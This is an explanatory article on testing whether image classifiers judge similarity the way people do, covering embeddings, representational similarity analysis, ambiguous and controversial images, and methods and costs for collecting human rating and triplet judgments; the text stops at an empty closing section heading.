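# Testing whether image classifiers see similarity as people do: human similarity judgments as a benchmark

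## What is compared when a classifier is tested against human similarity judgments

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of pictures it classifies correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how the classifier relates pictures to one another, such as whether it treats a cat as closer to a dog than to a truck, or where it places a scruffy animal that could be either a cat or a dog. People make such judgments easily, so researchers can ask them how alike certain images are, derive similarities for the same images from the classifier, and measure how closely the two agree. Each person's answer is called a similarity judgment, and is either a rating of a pair of images or a choice within a small set.

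Comparison with human similarity judgments can reveal differences between classifiers that accuracy does not. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) points out that two classes can be distinguishable under many different internal arrangements. Two networks could reach the same accuracy even if one places all its cat images close together and the other spreads them out by breed and pose, with the ambiguous ones near the dogs.

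### From an image to a table of similarities

A neural network processes an image in layers. The first layer takes in the pixel values, each later layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, and the final layer produces a score for every class. To see how the network represents an image, researchers usually record the output of the second-to-last layer. This list of numbers, a vector, is called the image's embedding. The networks in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), which sort images into 50 classes, produce embeddings of 512 numbers.

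Two numbers fix a point on a map. In the same way 512 numbers fix a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and the school formula for distance still works there:

$$d(x, y) = \sqrt{(x_1 - y_1)^2 + (x_2 - y_2)^2 + \dots + (x_{512} - y_{512})^2}$$

The shorter the distance between two images, the more similar they are taken to be. Many researchers instead use the cosine of the angle between the two images' vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. A similarity matrix is a table of the values for every pair of images, with a row and a column for each image. It is usually called a dissimilarity matrix if the entries are distances, since larger numbers then mean less similar images. The 2026 networks yielded a dissimilarity matrix for 1,000 photographs, which form 499,500 different pairs.

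### Why psychologists infer representations from similarity

No one can record a person's embedding this way, so psychologists have inferred it from judgments of similarity. *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling* (Groenen and Borg, 2013) describes the underlying assumption that a person comparing two objects places both in a "psychological space" whose dimensions are the objects' attributes, takes the difference on each dimension, and sums the differences into an overall distance. If judgments arise in roughly that way, enough of them should reveal the space. Multidimensional scaling is the family of methods that try to recover it. Given a similarity for each pair of objects, a computer searches for an arrangement of points in which similar objects lie close together.

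In *The Analysis of Proximities*, Roger Shepard (1962), a psychologist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, relaxed the method's requirements for the data. His program requires only that the data be some unknown monotonic function of the distances, meaning one that preserves their order, so a rating of 6 need not mean twice as much similarity as a rating of 3. Groenen and Borg illustrate the result with an experiment from 1957, in which 598 people who did not know Morse code heard pairs of Morse signals and said whether the two were the same. Scaling the confusion rates produces a flat map on which one direction follows the length of the signal and another its mix of dots and dashes, although neither property was an input to the analysis.

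Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012) argue in *Inverse MDS* that people judging similarity choose and weigh the properties themselves, so the researcher's guesses about what matters do not bias the answer. This is a reason to ask about similarity rather than a specific property such as size or furriness. The drawback is that nobody knows for certain which properties went into the judgment.

For a long time the evidence for such spaces came from small sets of simple stimuli such as shapes, colours and tones. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) instead used 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables, with 214,200 similarity judgments. They placed the images in a four-dimensional space and found that similarity falls off with distance along a curve that is steep at first and then flattens, as Shepard had predicted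 in 1987. Only the shape of the curve is a finding, because the scaling procedure arranges the points so that similarity falls with distance but does not fix how it falls.

The geometric model, which treats similarity as distance in a space, has had critics since the 1970s, including the philosopher Nelson Goodman and the psychologist Amos Tversky. The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A and does not change when C is added, but human similarity judgments can depend on the order of comparison and on the other items present. Kriegeskorte and Mur mention that people may judge Korea more similar to China than China to Korea, and that a cat and a dog may look more alike when a bird is added to the set. Defenders of the model answer that people re-weight the dimensions of the space to suit the task and the surrounding items. Similarity can then still be modeled as distance, but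 each person no longer has one fixed set of distances.

A standard classifier has one fixed set of similarities between images, whereas people's judgments depend on context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, using images of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With a picture of a deer as the reference, people excluded the canoe, but a model with fixed similarities grouped the cart with the canoe, presumably as vehicles, and excluded the dog. Human judgments can still serve as a benchmark if everyone judges the same images under the same question. The benchmark then requires only a stable pattern of answers, without assuming that people have a single true mental map.

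### The two matrices side by side

In this example with invented numbers, several people compare four images: a clear cat, an animal that could be a cat or a dog, a clear dog, and a truck. They rate each of the six pairs from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 6 (completely similar). Their average ratings are as follows.

| People's ratings | Clear cat | Cat or dog? | Clear dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
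| **Clear cat** | – | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| **Cat or dog?** | 4.6 | – | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| **Clear dog** | 2.8 | 4.2 | – | 0.5 |
| **Truck** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | – |

A classifier sees the same four images, and the cosines between its embeddings fill a second table.

| Classifier's cosines | Clear cat | Cat or dog? | Clear dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear cat** | – | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| **Cat or dog?** | 0.91 | – | 0.34 | 0.05 |
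| **Clear dog** | 0.38 | 0.34 | – | 0.11 |
| **Truck** | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 | – |

A rating of 4.6 and a cosine of 0.91 are on different scales, so the usual comparison looks only at the order of the pairs. Both tables rank the cat and the doubtful animal as the most similar pair, and both put the three truck pairs last in the same sequence. The orders differ only because of the doubtful animal. People place it between the cat and the dog, close to both. The classifier in effect treats it as a cat, and places it even further from the dog than the clear cat is. Almost any trained classifier would get the truck right, so nearly all that this small test can reveal about the classifier comes from the image of the doubtful animal.

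Comparing similarity tables also avoids having to match parts of the network to parts of the mind. No one knows which of a network's 512 numbers, if any, corresponds to anything in a person's head. Kriegeskorte and Kievit stress that two similarity tables can be compared without such a match, because both have the same images for rows and columns. A table made from brain recordings can be compared in the same way.

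The method builds on earlier procedures that turned a single table of similarities into a map. Warren Torgerson's scaling procedure of the 1950s was followed by Shepard's program and then by Joseph Kruskal's 1964 version, which had a firm statistical basis. *The topology of representational geometry* traces the step of matching one table against another to Shepard and Chipman's "second-order isomorphism", a correspondence between two sets of relations that can hold even if the things related have nothing in common. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues made this step a general tool of neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), which aimed to connect brain activity, behaviour and computational models. Deep networks became an obvious next candidate for comparison once they could classify objects about as well as people. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths compared network embeddings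 with people's ratings of photographs and then adjusted the embeddings to fit. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2017) tested two networks layer by layer against human judgments of object similarity. More recent work, including that of Born and colleagues, also uses models trained further to agree with people.

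### Hard labels, soft labels and label sources

Where the classifier puts the doubtful animal depends partly on how such images were labelled in its training data. A hard label names a single class. In CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, the animal's hard label might be "cat", which means 1 for cat and 0 for the nine other classes, the same as for the clear cat. A soft label spreads probability over several classes. If 28 of 50 people call the animal a cat, 21 a dog and one a deer, its soft label is 0.56 cat, 0.42 dog and 0.02 deer.

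Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, explain how labels shape embeddings by treating each class as a point at the centre of its members. With ten classes, a hard label of "cat" means that the image should lie closer to the cat centre than to each of the other nine, which gives nine comparisons. A soft label also ranks the other classes against each other (closer to dog than to deer, closer to deer than to truck), so ten different probabilities give 45 comparisons. An ambiguous animal labelled "cat" has the same hard label as a clear cat, so a classifier trained on hard labels can learn to distinguish the two only from the pixels.

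Soft labels for the same image can differ considerably between collection methods. The 50 people above each picked one class, and the researcher counted the votes. Another team might give each annotator ten sliders to rate how well each class describes the image. An annotator could then set "cat" to 0.7, "dog" to 0.6 and the other eight to 0.05 each. Scaled to a total of 1, these ratings give about 0.41 for cat and 0.35 for dog, with almost a quarter of the probability on classes that nobody would seriously propose. A label source is one such way of obtaining labels, with its own annotators, interface and rule for combining answers.

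Sucholutsky and colleagues compared several sources of labels for the same CIFAR-10 images. They warn that annotators' error rates probably differ between sources, since the participants and procedures differed. If labels from one source match human similarity judgments better than labels from another, they may capture more of how people see, or they may just contain fewer mistakes. The similarity judgments are a separate set of human answers, with errors of their own.

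### Different objects and distorted copies

"Similarity" also names a different kind of test, in which people compare an image with damaged versions of itself. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known one, BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity), which contains 484,000 human judgments. In its main task, a person sees a small patch of a photograph and two altered copies, perhaps one blurred and one noisy, and chooses the copy closer to the original. The patches are only 64 by 64 pixels, partly to keep the meaning of the scene from influencing the choice. Zhang and colleagues note that people hold several senses of similarity at once, and ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. With such small patches, people judge low-level appearance, and they never compare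 different objects, such as a cat and a dog.

Classifiers that are better at recognising objects do not always agree better with people about distorted images. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, trained hundreds of classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and scored them on BAPPS. Agreement with people rose with classification accuracy up to a modest level, then fell. ResNet-18, with 52.0% accuracy, scored 68.5, while EfficientNet-B5, with 66.3%, scored 67.2. The 1.3-point gap is small, but so is the usable range, since an untrained network scores 64.3 and disagreement among the raters caps the score at 73.9. The cause of the decline remains unclear. Kumar and colleagues found no correlation between a model's sensitivity to distortions and its score, which counts against the explanation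 that good classifiers learn to ignore blur and noise because these rarely change what an object is.

This evidence is indirect, because it measures classification accuracy rather than agreement with people about which objects are alike, but it is enough to rule out using a BAPPS score in place of a test on cats, dogs and trucks. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats agreement with humans as several properties. It scores one family of models separately on BAPPS and on how well they reproduce the spread of people's class choices.

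### What a match would establish

If the two matrices agree, the classifier orders these pairs of images much as people do when they answer this question. Changing the question can change the human order. Marjieh and colleagues showed a second group the animal, fruit and vegetable images and asked how likely it was that the second item in a pair shared an invented enzyme with the first. These answers correlated with the plain similarity ratings at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and only 0.36 for vegetables. Each pair had just nine or ten ratings per question, so noise must have lowered these correlations somewhat. Even so, a model that matched one of the two vegetable tables perfectly would correlate at only 0.36 with the other.

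Agreement between similarity matrices is weak evidence that two systems work the same way. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with small artificial networks whose tasks the experimenters set. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even were less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only simple linear features. The simple features dominated the embeddings and therefore the similarity matrices.

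A match also does not show that the classifier groups images for the same reasons people do. In *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, a model made only of category labels, with weights fitted to the data, almost fully explained people's similarity judgments for a varied set of object images. The judgments fell into four main clusters (humans, other animals, natural objects, manmade objects), which the labels reproduce without using any image data. A classifier that has learned little beyond the categories could therefore also do well on such images.

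## Choosing the images, and what ambiguous ones add

Researchers can make the category shortcut less useful by including images whose category is itself in doubt. To find such images they need a measure of doubt, and the usual one is the entropy of people's class answers. If a share $p_c$ of the people who see an image choose class $c$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where classes that nobody chose count as zero. Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer. With ten classes it can reach 3.32 bits, when the answers spread evenly over all of them. An even split between two classes gives exactly 1 bit, and a 90/10 split gives about 0.47 bits. The doubtful animal with 28 votes for cat, 21 for dog and one for deer comes to 1.11 bits.

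Estimating entropy reliably takes many votes per image. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 votes for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Even with that many votes, one accidental click on an otherwise unanimous image produces an entropy of 0.14 bits, so a small entropy is weak evidence that anyone saw the image differently.

Truly ambiguous images are scarce in ordinary collections. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) notes high consensus in CIFAR-10H, though some images remain uncertain. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) wanted a subset that covered the whole range of ambiguity, so they divided the images into ten bins by entropy and drew up to 200 from each. This gave them 1,103 images out of a possible 2,000, so at least five bins must have had fewer than 200 images, presumably the high-entropy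 ones.

### Why clear images make an easy test

Suppose a test uses 100 clear images, ten from each of ten classes. They form 4,950 pairs, and in 450 of these (45 per class) both images belong to the same class. People will rate almost all of the 450 as more alike than the rest. A model that uses only the labels, scoring same-class pairs 1 and all others 0, reproduces that difference.

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two sources put the pairs in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. If people ranked all 450 same-class pairs above all the others, with no ties, the labels-only model would score 0.50. It would fall short of 1 because it treats the other 4,500 pairs as equally similar.

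The score also rises a great deal because six of CIFAR-10's classes are animals and four are vehicles. After the same-class pairs, the model can rank the 2,100 pairs that combine two different animal classes or two different vehicle classes above the 2,400 pairs of an animal and a vehicle. If people's order respected these three groups, the score would be 0.90. Real ratings follow the groups less neatly, but even a somewhat lower score would look impressive.

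Jozwik and colleagues had sixteen people arrange 92 photographs of objects, cut out from their backgrounds, so that similar ones lay close together. All but one said afterwards that they had arranged them by category. Every model built from category labels, except one limited to narrow categories such as "great dane", predicted the arrangements better than any layer of the two networks. Adding network layers to the full category model did not improve its predictions. With images like these, the comparison was unlikely to reveal whether a network had captured finer structure correctly.

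Ambiguous images weaken the shortcut because labels predict their similarity to other images poorly. Suppose an animal that looks partly like a cat and partly like a dog has the hard label "cat". The label predicts that it is as similar to a clear cat as two clear cats are to each other, and no closer to a dog than to a frog. People's ratings contradict both predictions. To order these pairs as people do, a model needs some information about how dog-like the animal looks.

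The shortcut still partly works, because even a very ambiguous animal is clearly not a truck, and a classifier can raise its score by separating animals from vehicles. A separate score for the pairs within each of these two groups is therefore worth computing.

### What ambiguous images cost

Ambiguous images can lower the correlation even for a perfect model, because they narrow the range of similarities. On a scale from 0 to 6, clear images give many pairs near 0 and a fair number near 6. Doubtful ones bring more pairs towards the middle, while the noise in the ratings stays at least as large. If a model matched people's true average similarities exactly, its ordinary (Pearson) correlation with the measured averages would be

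$$r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is the standard deviation of the true similarities across pairs, and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the standard deviation of the rating errors. With noise of 0.5 points and a true spread of 2 points, a perfect model scores 0.97. If the spread shrinks to 0.5 points, the same model scores 0.71. Rank correlation falls similarly. So a lower score on ambiguous images is not proof that a classifier handles them badly, unless the researcher has also estimated the best attainable score for each set.

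A narrower range also means more near-ties, such as the doubtful animal's ratings of 4.6 with the clear cat and 4.2 with the clear dog. Rating errors reverse the order of near-ties more often than the order of ratings that are further apart.

Averaging the ratings causes a different problem. Suppose one image clearly shows a cat and the other shows an animal that could be a cat or a dog. Half the raters see a cat in the second image and rate the pair 6, while the other half see a dog and rate it 1. The mean is 3.5, which another pair could also get if all the raters chose 3 or 4. A model that gives both pairs a similarity of 3.5 matches the averages perfectly, but it doesn't match any rater's judgment of the first pair.

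*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) describes the same difficulty in economics. If 60% of choices favour A over B, each person may choose A with probability 0.6, or 60% of people may always choose A and the rest always B. Si looked for evidence to distinguish these cases in 192,000 existing answers about which of two distorted copies looked more like an original photograph.

The test assumes that if everyone shared one scale, and chose less consistently only when two options were close on it, their majorities would follow a rule. If most people chose A over B and most chose B over C, then a majority at least as large as either of those would choose A over C. The answers broke this rule, so either some comparisons are harder than others regardless of distance on the scale, or people differ. Si found that differences between people accounted for more of the answers, even though that explanation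 allows fewer randomly generated patterns. This evidence is indirect because the public data do not identify individuals, and it concerns distorted copies rather than different objects. But it does show that pooled similarity answers from several people who are each consistent can look like answers from one unsure person.

Pooling can even produce a pattern that no model could match. Suppose people rank a cat, a dog and a fox by their similarity to the doubtful animal. From most to least similar, a third rank them cat, dog, fox, another third dog, fox, cat, and the rest fox, cat, dog. Two thirds then find the animal closer to the cat than to the dog, two thirds closer to the dog than to the fox, and two thirds closer to the fox than to the cat. No set of distances satisfies all three majorities, although each person's ranking is consistent. Averaged ratings cannot form such a cycle, but they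 hide the three groups just as much.

### Letting classifiers pick the images

Sucholutsky and colleagues collected similarity ratings for two sets of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, which they "deliberately chose" for ambiguity. They selected the images using classifiers' predictions rather than people's votes. They had trained these classifiers on the various kinds of labels, and they made sure that no classifier made predictions for an image it had been trained on.

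For one set they looked for images with high average prediction entropy, meaning that the classifiers were individually unsure. For the other they looked for images on which the classifiers contradicted each other, measured by the relative entropy between their predictions:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c p_c \log_2 \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Relative entropy is 0 when two predictions $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows as they diverge. Its value depends on which prediction comes first, so they used a symmetric version and averaged it over all pairs of models. In an invented case with two classifiers and two classes, the rules favour different images.

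| Image | Classifier A | Classifier B | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both unsure** | 50% cat, 50% dog | 50% cat, 50% dog | 1.00 bit | 0 bits |
| **Opposite answers** | 90% cat, 10% dog | 10% cat, 90% dog | 0.47 bits | 2.54 bits |

Neither rule guarantees that people will find an image ambiguous. Two classifiers can label a clear image of a dog differently if one has learned a bad way of identifying dogs. The sets that Sucholutsky and colleagues obtained do contain real borderline cases, along with noisy pictures and images that could belong to many classes.

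Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, measured how closely people's uncertainty about an image matches a classifier's. They generated handwritten digits that one classifier rated almost equally likely to be either of two numbers, or that two classifiers labeled differently, and asked 246 people which digit they saw. People agreed almost completely (entropy near zero) on about half of the nearly 20,000 images. For a small version of the standard VGG network, the rank correlation between its entropy and people's was only 0.08, but it rose to 0.74 after further training on human answers. Restricted range may again partly explain the low initial correlation, since the images came from the edge of the classifiers' categories.

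Digits may be an unusually hard case because people read them so easily. For generated facial expressions, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) reports human entropies mostly between 0.5 and 2.0. The amount of ambiguity found with a model-based rule therefore seems to depend on the kind of image, so researchers should check the chosen images against human votes.

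Using models to select the images also limits what the scores mean. The chosen images over-represent cases that are difficult for the selecting classifiers, so a correlation measured on them does not estimate the correlation on ordinary photographs. Comparisons between models can be unfair too. Sucholutsky and colleagues scored the embeddings of the same classifiers that had picked the images. The score of a classifier added later is not directly comparable, because nobody searched for images that are difficult for it.

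Selecting images by the entropy of human votes, as Singh and colleagues did, avoids favouring any classifier but requires dozens of votes per image beforehand. If those votes are also one of the label sources under test, the selected labels from that source will be noisier than usual, because some images reach the highest measured entropy through stray clicks. A researcher can avoid this by selecting images with one half of the votes and building the soft labels from the other half.

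### Choosing images that divide the candidates

There is still a good reason to let the candidate models influence the selection. Accurate classifiers mostly agree about ordinary images, so human answers to those images rarely favour one classifier over another. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed using images on which the models make different predictions. If one model labels an image a cat and another labels it a horse, each human answer counts against at least one of them.

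They generated such images for seven CIFAR-10 classifiers. Starting from random noise, a program changed the pixels until two models each confidently assigned the image to a different class. Many of the classifiers labelled these images with high confidence, but people often saw no object at all. Sixty people then rated how likely each class was to be present. Across all the images, which included some ordinary photographs, the ratings were best predicted by a network trained both to classify images and to model what they look like. On the ordinary photographs alone, a conventional network did best.

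That experiment concerned class answers. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, applied the idea to similarity. They took six networks of the same design that had trained on different tasks, and asked people to order pairs of computer-generated faces by how different they looked. Each of three groups of 30 people saw one set of pairs:

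- pairs drawn at random;
- pairs spread evenly from identical to very different;
- pairs that a program had adjusted so that the six networks would predict different orders.

People judged the evenly spread pairs very consistently, as one would expect from a wide range. But every network scored close to the best possible on these pairs, with only small differences between networks. Only the adjusted pairs produced a clear winner, a network that had learned to recover the 3D settings behind a computer-generated face. A wide range therefore raises correlations but does not necessarily help to tell models apart, the reverse of what ambiguous or controversial images do. Golan and colleagues recommend treating a score on controversial images as a test statistic for comparing models, not as an absolute benchmark.

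They also warned that the winner had an advantage because it had trained on faces from the same generator that made the test images. A larger experiment with 864 people, reported in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It again found no significant difference between any two of the six networks on random frontal faces, but clear differences on controversial ones. The 2022 winner was still among the best on faces from the generator it had trained on, but the best on photorealistic faces from another generator was a network trained to identify people in real photographs.

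Within each kind of face, the networks ranked in mostly the same order on controversial pairs as on random ones, but with wider gaps between them. This is more reassuring than the result for CIFAR-10, where the winner changed. A likely reason is that the face generator kept the controversial images recognisable as faces, while the CIFAR-10 images started from noise and could end up very unlike any photograph. Picking controversial images from an existing collection, as Sucholutsky and colleagues did, is safer in this respect. However, they selected images whose class the classifiers disagreed about. For a similarity test, it is better to select for disagreement about the order of pairs, because two classifiers can disagree about an image's class without ordering many pairs differently.

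A sensible design would use a random sample of images to estimate how well a classifier agrees with people on ordinary images, and a controversial set to decide between classifiers.

### Is disagreement between people error or perception?

How to treat the answers to ambiguous images depends on why people disagree. Singh and colleagues argue that when an image is truly ambiguous, the spread of answers is the correct description, and reducing it to one label loses information. Researchers who work on labelling often assume instead that each image has one correct answer, which annotators report with some error, so they collect more answers and take the majority or the mean.

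They tested this by training classifiers on their CIFAR-10H subset with either the full spread of votes or only the majority class. Accuracy was about the same, at 78.1% and 78.5%. The classifiers trained on the full spread came closer to the human votes, with a relative entropy of 0.41 against 0.60. Their uncertainty also followed people's more closely from image to image, with a correlation of 0.49 against 0.35.

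This shows that disagreement depends on the image in a way a classifier can learn, which would not be true if people clicked wrongly at the same rate on every image. The disagreement may still not be perceptual, because people also make more mistakes on blurry pictures, and a classifier could learn to predict those mistakes.

If disagreement were only random error, a person's earlier answers would not help predict their later ones. Wei and colleagues trained a model on all participants' answers and then adjusted a copy to each person. The adjusted copy predicted new answers better for 241 of the 246 people, by about five percentage points on average, and it helped most on high-entropy images. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from stable differences between people. But the gain is modest, and a stable difference could also be a habit of answering, such as preferring certain digits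 when in doubt.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multiview Representation Learning from Crowdsourced Triplet Comparisons*, go furthest in treating minority answers as legitimate. They showed people three images and asked which two were most similar. Given three dogs, one person may pair the two with the same coat colour and another the two with the same face shape. Lu and colleagues assume that an answer that differs from the majority's reflects a less common view of the images rather than a mistake.

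Their network therefore produces two embeddings for every image and learns how much weight each person gives to each one. On coloured digits, where the two natural views are colour and number, it predicted 69% of people's answers to questions about new images, compared with 46% for a network with a single embedding. For dogs the figures were 49% and 35%, and guessing would give 33%. Adding two more embeddings raised the result for dogs only to 52%.

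A more flexible model should fit people's answers better, so these gains alone are not conclusive. The dog embeddings also grouped the animals by breed more accurately, which is stronger evidence because the network never received the breed labels. Still, the experiment did not test the assumption that minority answers are never mistakes. Lu and colleagues excluded only people who answered suspiciously fast, so any other careless answers also went into the two views.

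Both explanations can be true, probably to different degrees for different images. To separate them, a researcher needs to ask the same people the same questions again. Someone who sees a dog will tend to give the same answer twice, while someone who misclicked or guessed will often change it. Sucholutsky and colleagues collected too few ratings to make this distinction. They aimed for five ratings per pair, and each participant rated only about 80 of the 9,900 pairs, so a pair with the ratings 6, 6, 1, 1 and 6 could reflect two ways of seeing the animal or two careless raters.

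## Collecting the human judgments

Whether ratings of 6, 6, 1, 1 and 6 can be interpreted depends partly on how the researcher asked for them. Sucholutsky and colleagues had people rate pairs on a scale. Others have people compare three images, pick the best matches from a grid, or arrange a whole set on a screen. These formats differ greatly in cost, and each relies on a different assumption about the people who answer.

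| Format | Question | Different questions for 100 images | Most information per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pair rating** | How alike are these two, from 0 to 6? | 4,950 | 2.8 bits |
| **Anchored triplet** | Is x more like y or z? | 485,100 | 1 bit |
| **Odd-one-out** | Which of these three is the odd one out? | 161,700 | 1.6 bits |
| **Closest two of eight** | Which two are most like the centre image, and in what order? | about 17 trillion | 5.8 bits |
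| **Arrangement** | Place similar images close together | one screen can hold all 100 | no fixed limit |

The last column follows from the number of possible answers, because a choice among $m$ options carries at most $\log_2 m$ bits. Real answers carry less, since some options are much more likely than others and people make mistakes.

### Rating pairs

A set of $n$ images forms $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 100 images form 4,950. *Comparing brain, human, and machine perceptual similarity of visual images* collected ratings from 0 to 6 for every pair of 100 photographs and averaged the answers of three to six people. The Psychonomic Society's *Telling apart Santas, stockings, and sneaky Waldos* puts the time for rating all pairs of 30 items at 25 to 30 minutes, or about four seconds a pair. At that pace, rating 4,950 pairs once takes about five hours, and collecting five ratings of each takes about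 25 hours. Researchers therefore divide the pairs among many people.

Dividing the work causes a problem, because people use scales differently. One person may give most pairs a 4, 5 or 6, while another who sees the images the same way gives them a 1, 2 or 3. If the first person compares the doubtful animal with the cat and the second compares it with the dog, the animal will look more cat-like than either person thinks it is. Researchers commonly correct for this by subtracting each person's average from their ratings and dividing by the spread. This works only if everyone rated a similar mix of pairs, so the researcher should assign pairs at random.

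A person's use of the scale can also drift. Kriegeskorte and Mur point out that earlier judgments are no longer visible when a new pair appears, so a 4 may mean something different after an hour. But because people judge each pair separately, their ratings need not fit any geometric model and can therefore provide evidence against such a model.

### Choosing among three images

Triplet questions avoid the scale. Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014), in *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, describe the usual form, in which a person sees an image x and chooses which of two others, y or z, is more like it. Any of the $n$ images can be x, and the other $n-1$ images form $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ pairs, so the number of questions is

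$$\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{2}$$

A set of 100 images gives 485,100 triplet questions. Doubling the set to 200 images roughly quadruples the number of pairs, to 19,900, but multiplies the number of triplet questions by about eight, to 3,940,200.

The odd-one-out version treats all three images alike, so each set of three needs one question instead of three. Choosing the truck as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a truck answers two of the anchored questions, because it implies that the cat is more like the dog than the truck and that the dog is more like the cat than the truck. It doesn't show whether the truck is more like the cat or the dog. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) describes the same task as choosing the most similar of the three possible pairs, which leaves the third image as the odd one out.

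With a small set of objects, researchers can test every possible triplet. *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations* used 45 objects, which form 14,190 triplets. The experimenters split these into 43 groups of 330 and gave each participant a different group.

The largest odd-one-out collection belongs to THINGS, a database of photographs of everyday objects. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, used one photograph for each of 1,854 kinds of object, which gives 1.06 billion possible triplets. The full set has 4.70 million answers from 12,340 people, up from 1.46 million answers in an early release, but still less than half a percent of the possible triplets. Participants typically took 2.8 seconds per answer and earned 10 cents for 20 answers.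 At that rate, the 5.5 million answers collected before exclusions would cost about $27,600, not counting the platform's fee.

The similarity of two objects is the probability that people exclude the third image, averaged over all possible third images. Each pair appeared in only about eight answers on average, too few to estimate this probability directly. Hebart and colleagues therefore fitted an embedding to all the answers and computed the similarities from its predictions. Unlike a table of average ratings, their similarity matrix depends partly on the assumptions of a statistical model.

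Random triplets suit such a varied collection better than they suit a small set of ambiguous images. Suppose a set has ten images from each of CIFAR-10's six animal and four vehicle classes. Of its 161,700 triplets, 117,600 (73%) mix animals and vehicles. People will nearly always choose the lone animal or vehicle as the odd one out, however ambiguous the animals are. A researcher interested in finer distinctions should mostly use triplets that are all animals or all vehicles.

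### Asking fewer questions

Many triplet answers can be predicted from others. If someone finds x more like y than z, and more like z than w, the researcher shouldn't need to ask whether x is more like y or w. Ranking 99 images by their similarity to x takes 4,851 comparisons if the researcher asks for all of them, but a perfectly consistent person could in principle complete the ranking in little more than 500.

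An embedding reduces the requirement further, because a limited number of coordinates then has to account for all the answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues derive a number of randomly chosen odd-one-out questions that is sure to be enough:

$$N \geq \frac{m\,d\,\ln(k+1) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $m$ is the number of images, $d$ the number of dimensions, and $k+1$ the number of values each coordinate can take. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the embedding's error rate on new questions will exceed its error rate on the collected ones by less than $\varepsilon$. For 100 images, ten dimensions, seven values, $\delta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 98,000 questions.

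This requirement is very cautious. For the 1,854 THINGS images and 49 dimensions, the same settings require 8.8 million answers, yet a model trained on the first 1.46 million predicted new choices about as well as the noise in people's answers allowed. The rate of growth is more useful. If the number of dimensions stays the same, the requirement rises in proportion to the number of images, while the number of possible triplets rises with the cube of that number. Fine distinctions seem to need more data, since using the full THINGS set hardly changed overall accuracy but improved the predicted similarities within categories such as animals.

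Researchers can also collect several comparisons on one screen. Wilber and colleagues showed people a picture of food beside a grid of others and asked them to mark the ones that "taste most similar". Choosing $k$ images from a grid of $n$ yields $k(n-k)$ triplets, because each marked image is judged closer to the reference than each unmarked one. Choosing 4 from 16 typically takes 9.6 seconds and gives 48 triplets, while choosing 1 from 4 takes 3.6 seconds and gives 3. Wilber and colleagues estimated that collecting all 485,100 triplets for their 100 pictures would cost about $140 with the larger grid and $6,737.50 one at a time.

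The 48 triplets carry less information than 48 separate answers would. There are only 1,820 ways to choose 4 images from 16, so a screen provides at most 10.8 bits. Grids also cover the images unevenly, because images that people often choose appear in more of the resulting triplets. In simulations, an embedding needed more grid triplets than random ones to reach the same quality, but far fewer screens. With human answers to the large grid, a 75-cent embedding was about as good as a $5 embedding from random triplets. Wilber and colleagues generated these random triplets from an embedding fitted to all the grid answers, rather than collecting them from people. The price was also low partly because the pay was low. They paid one cent per screen of any size, and the typical worker on the large grid earned only $3.76 an hour.

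### Choosing questions as the answers come in

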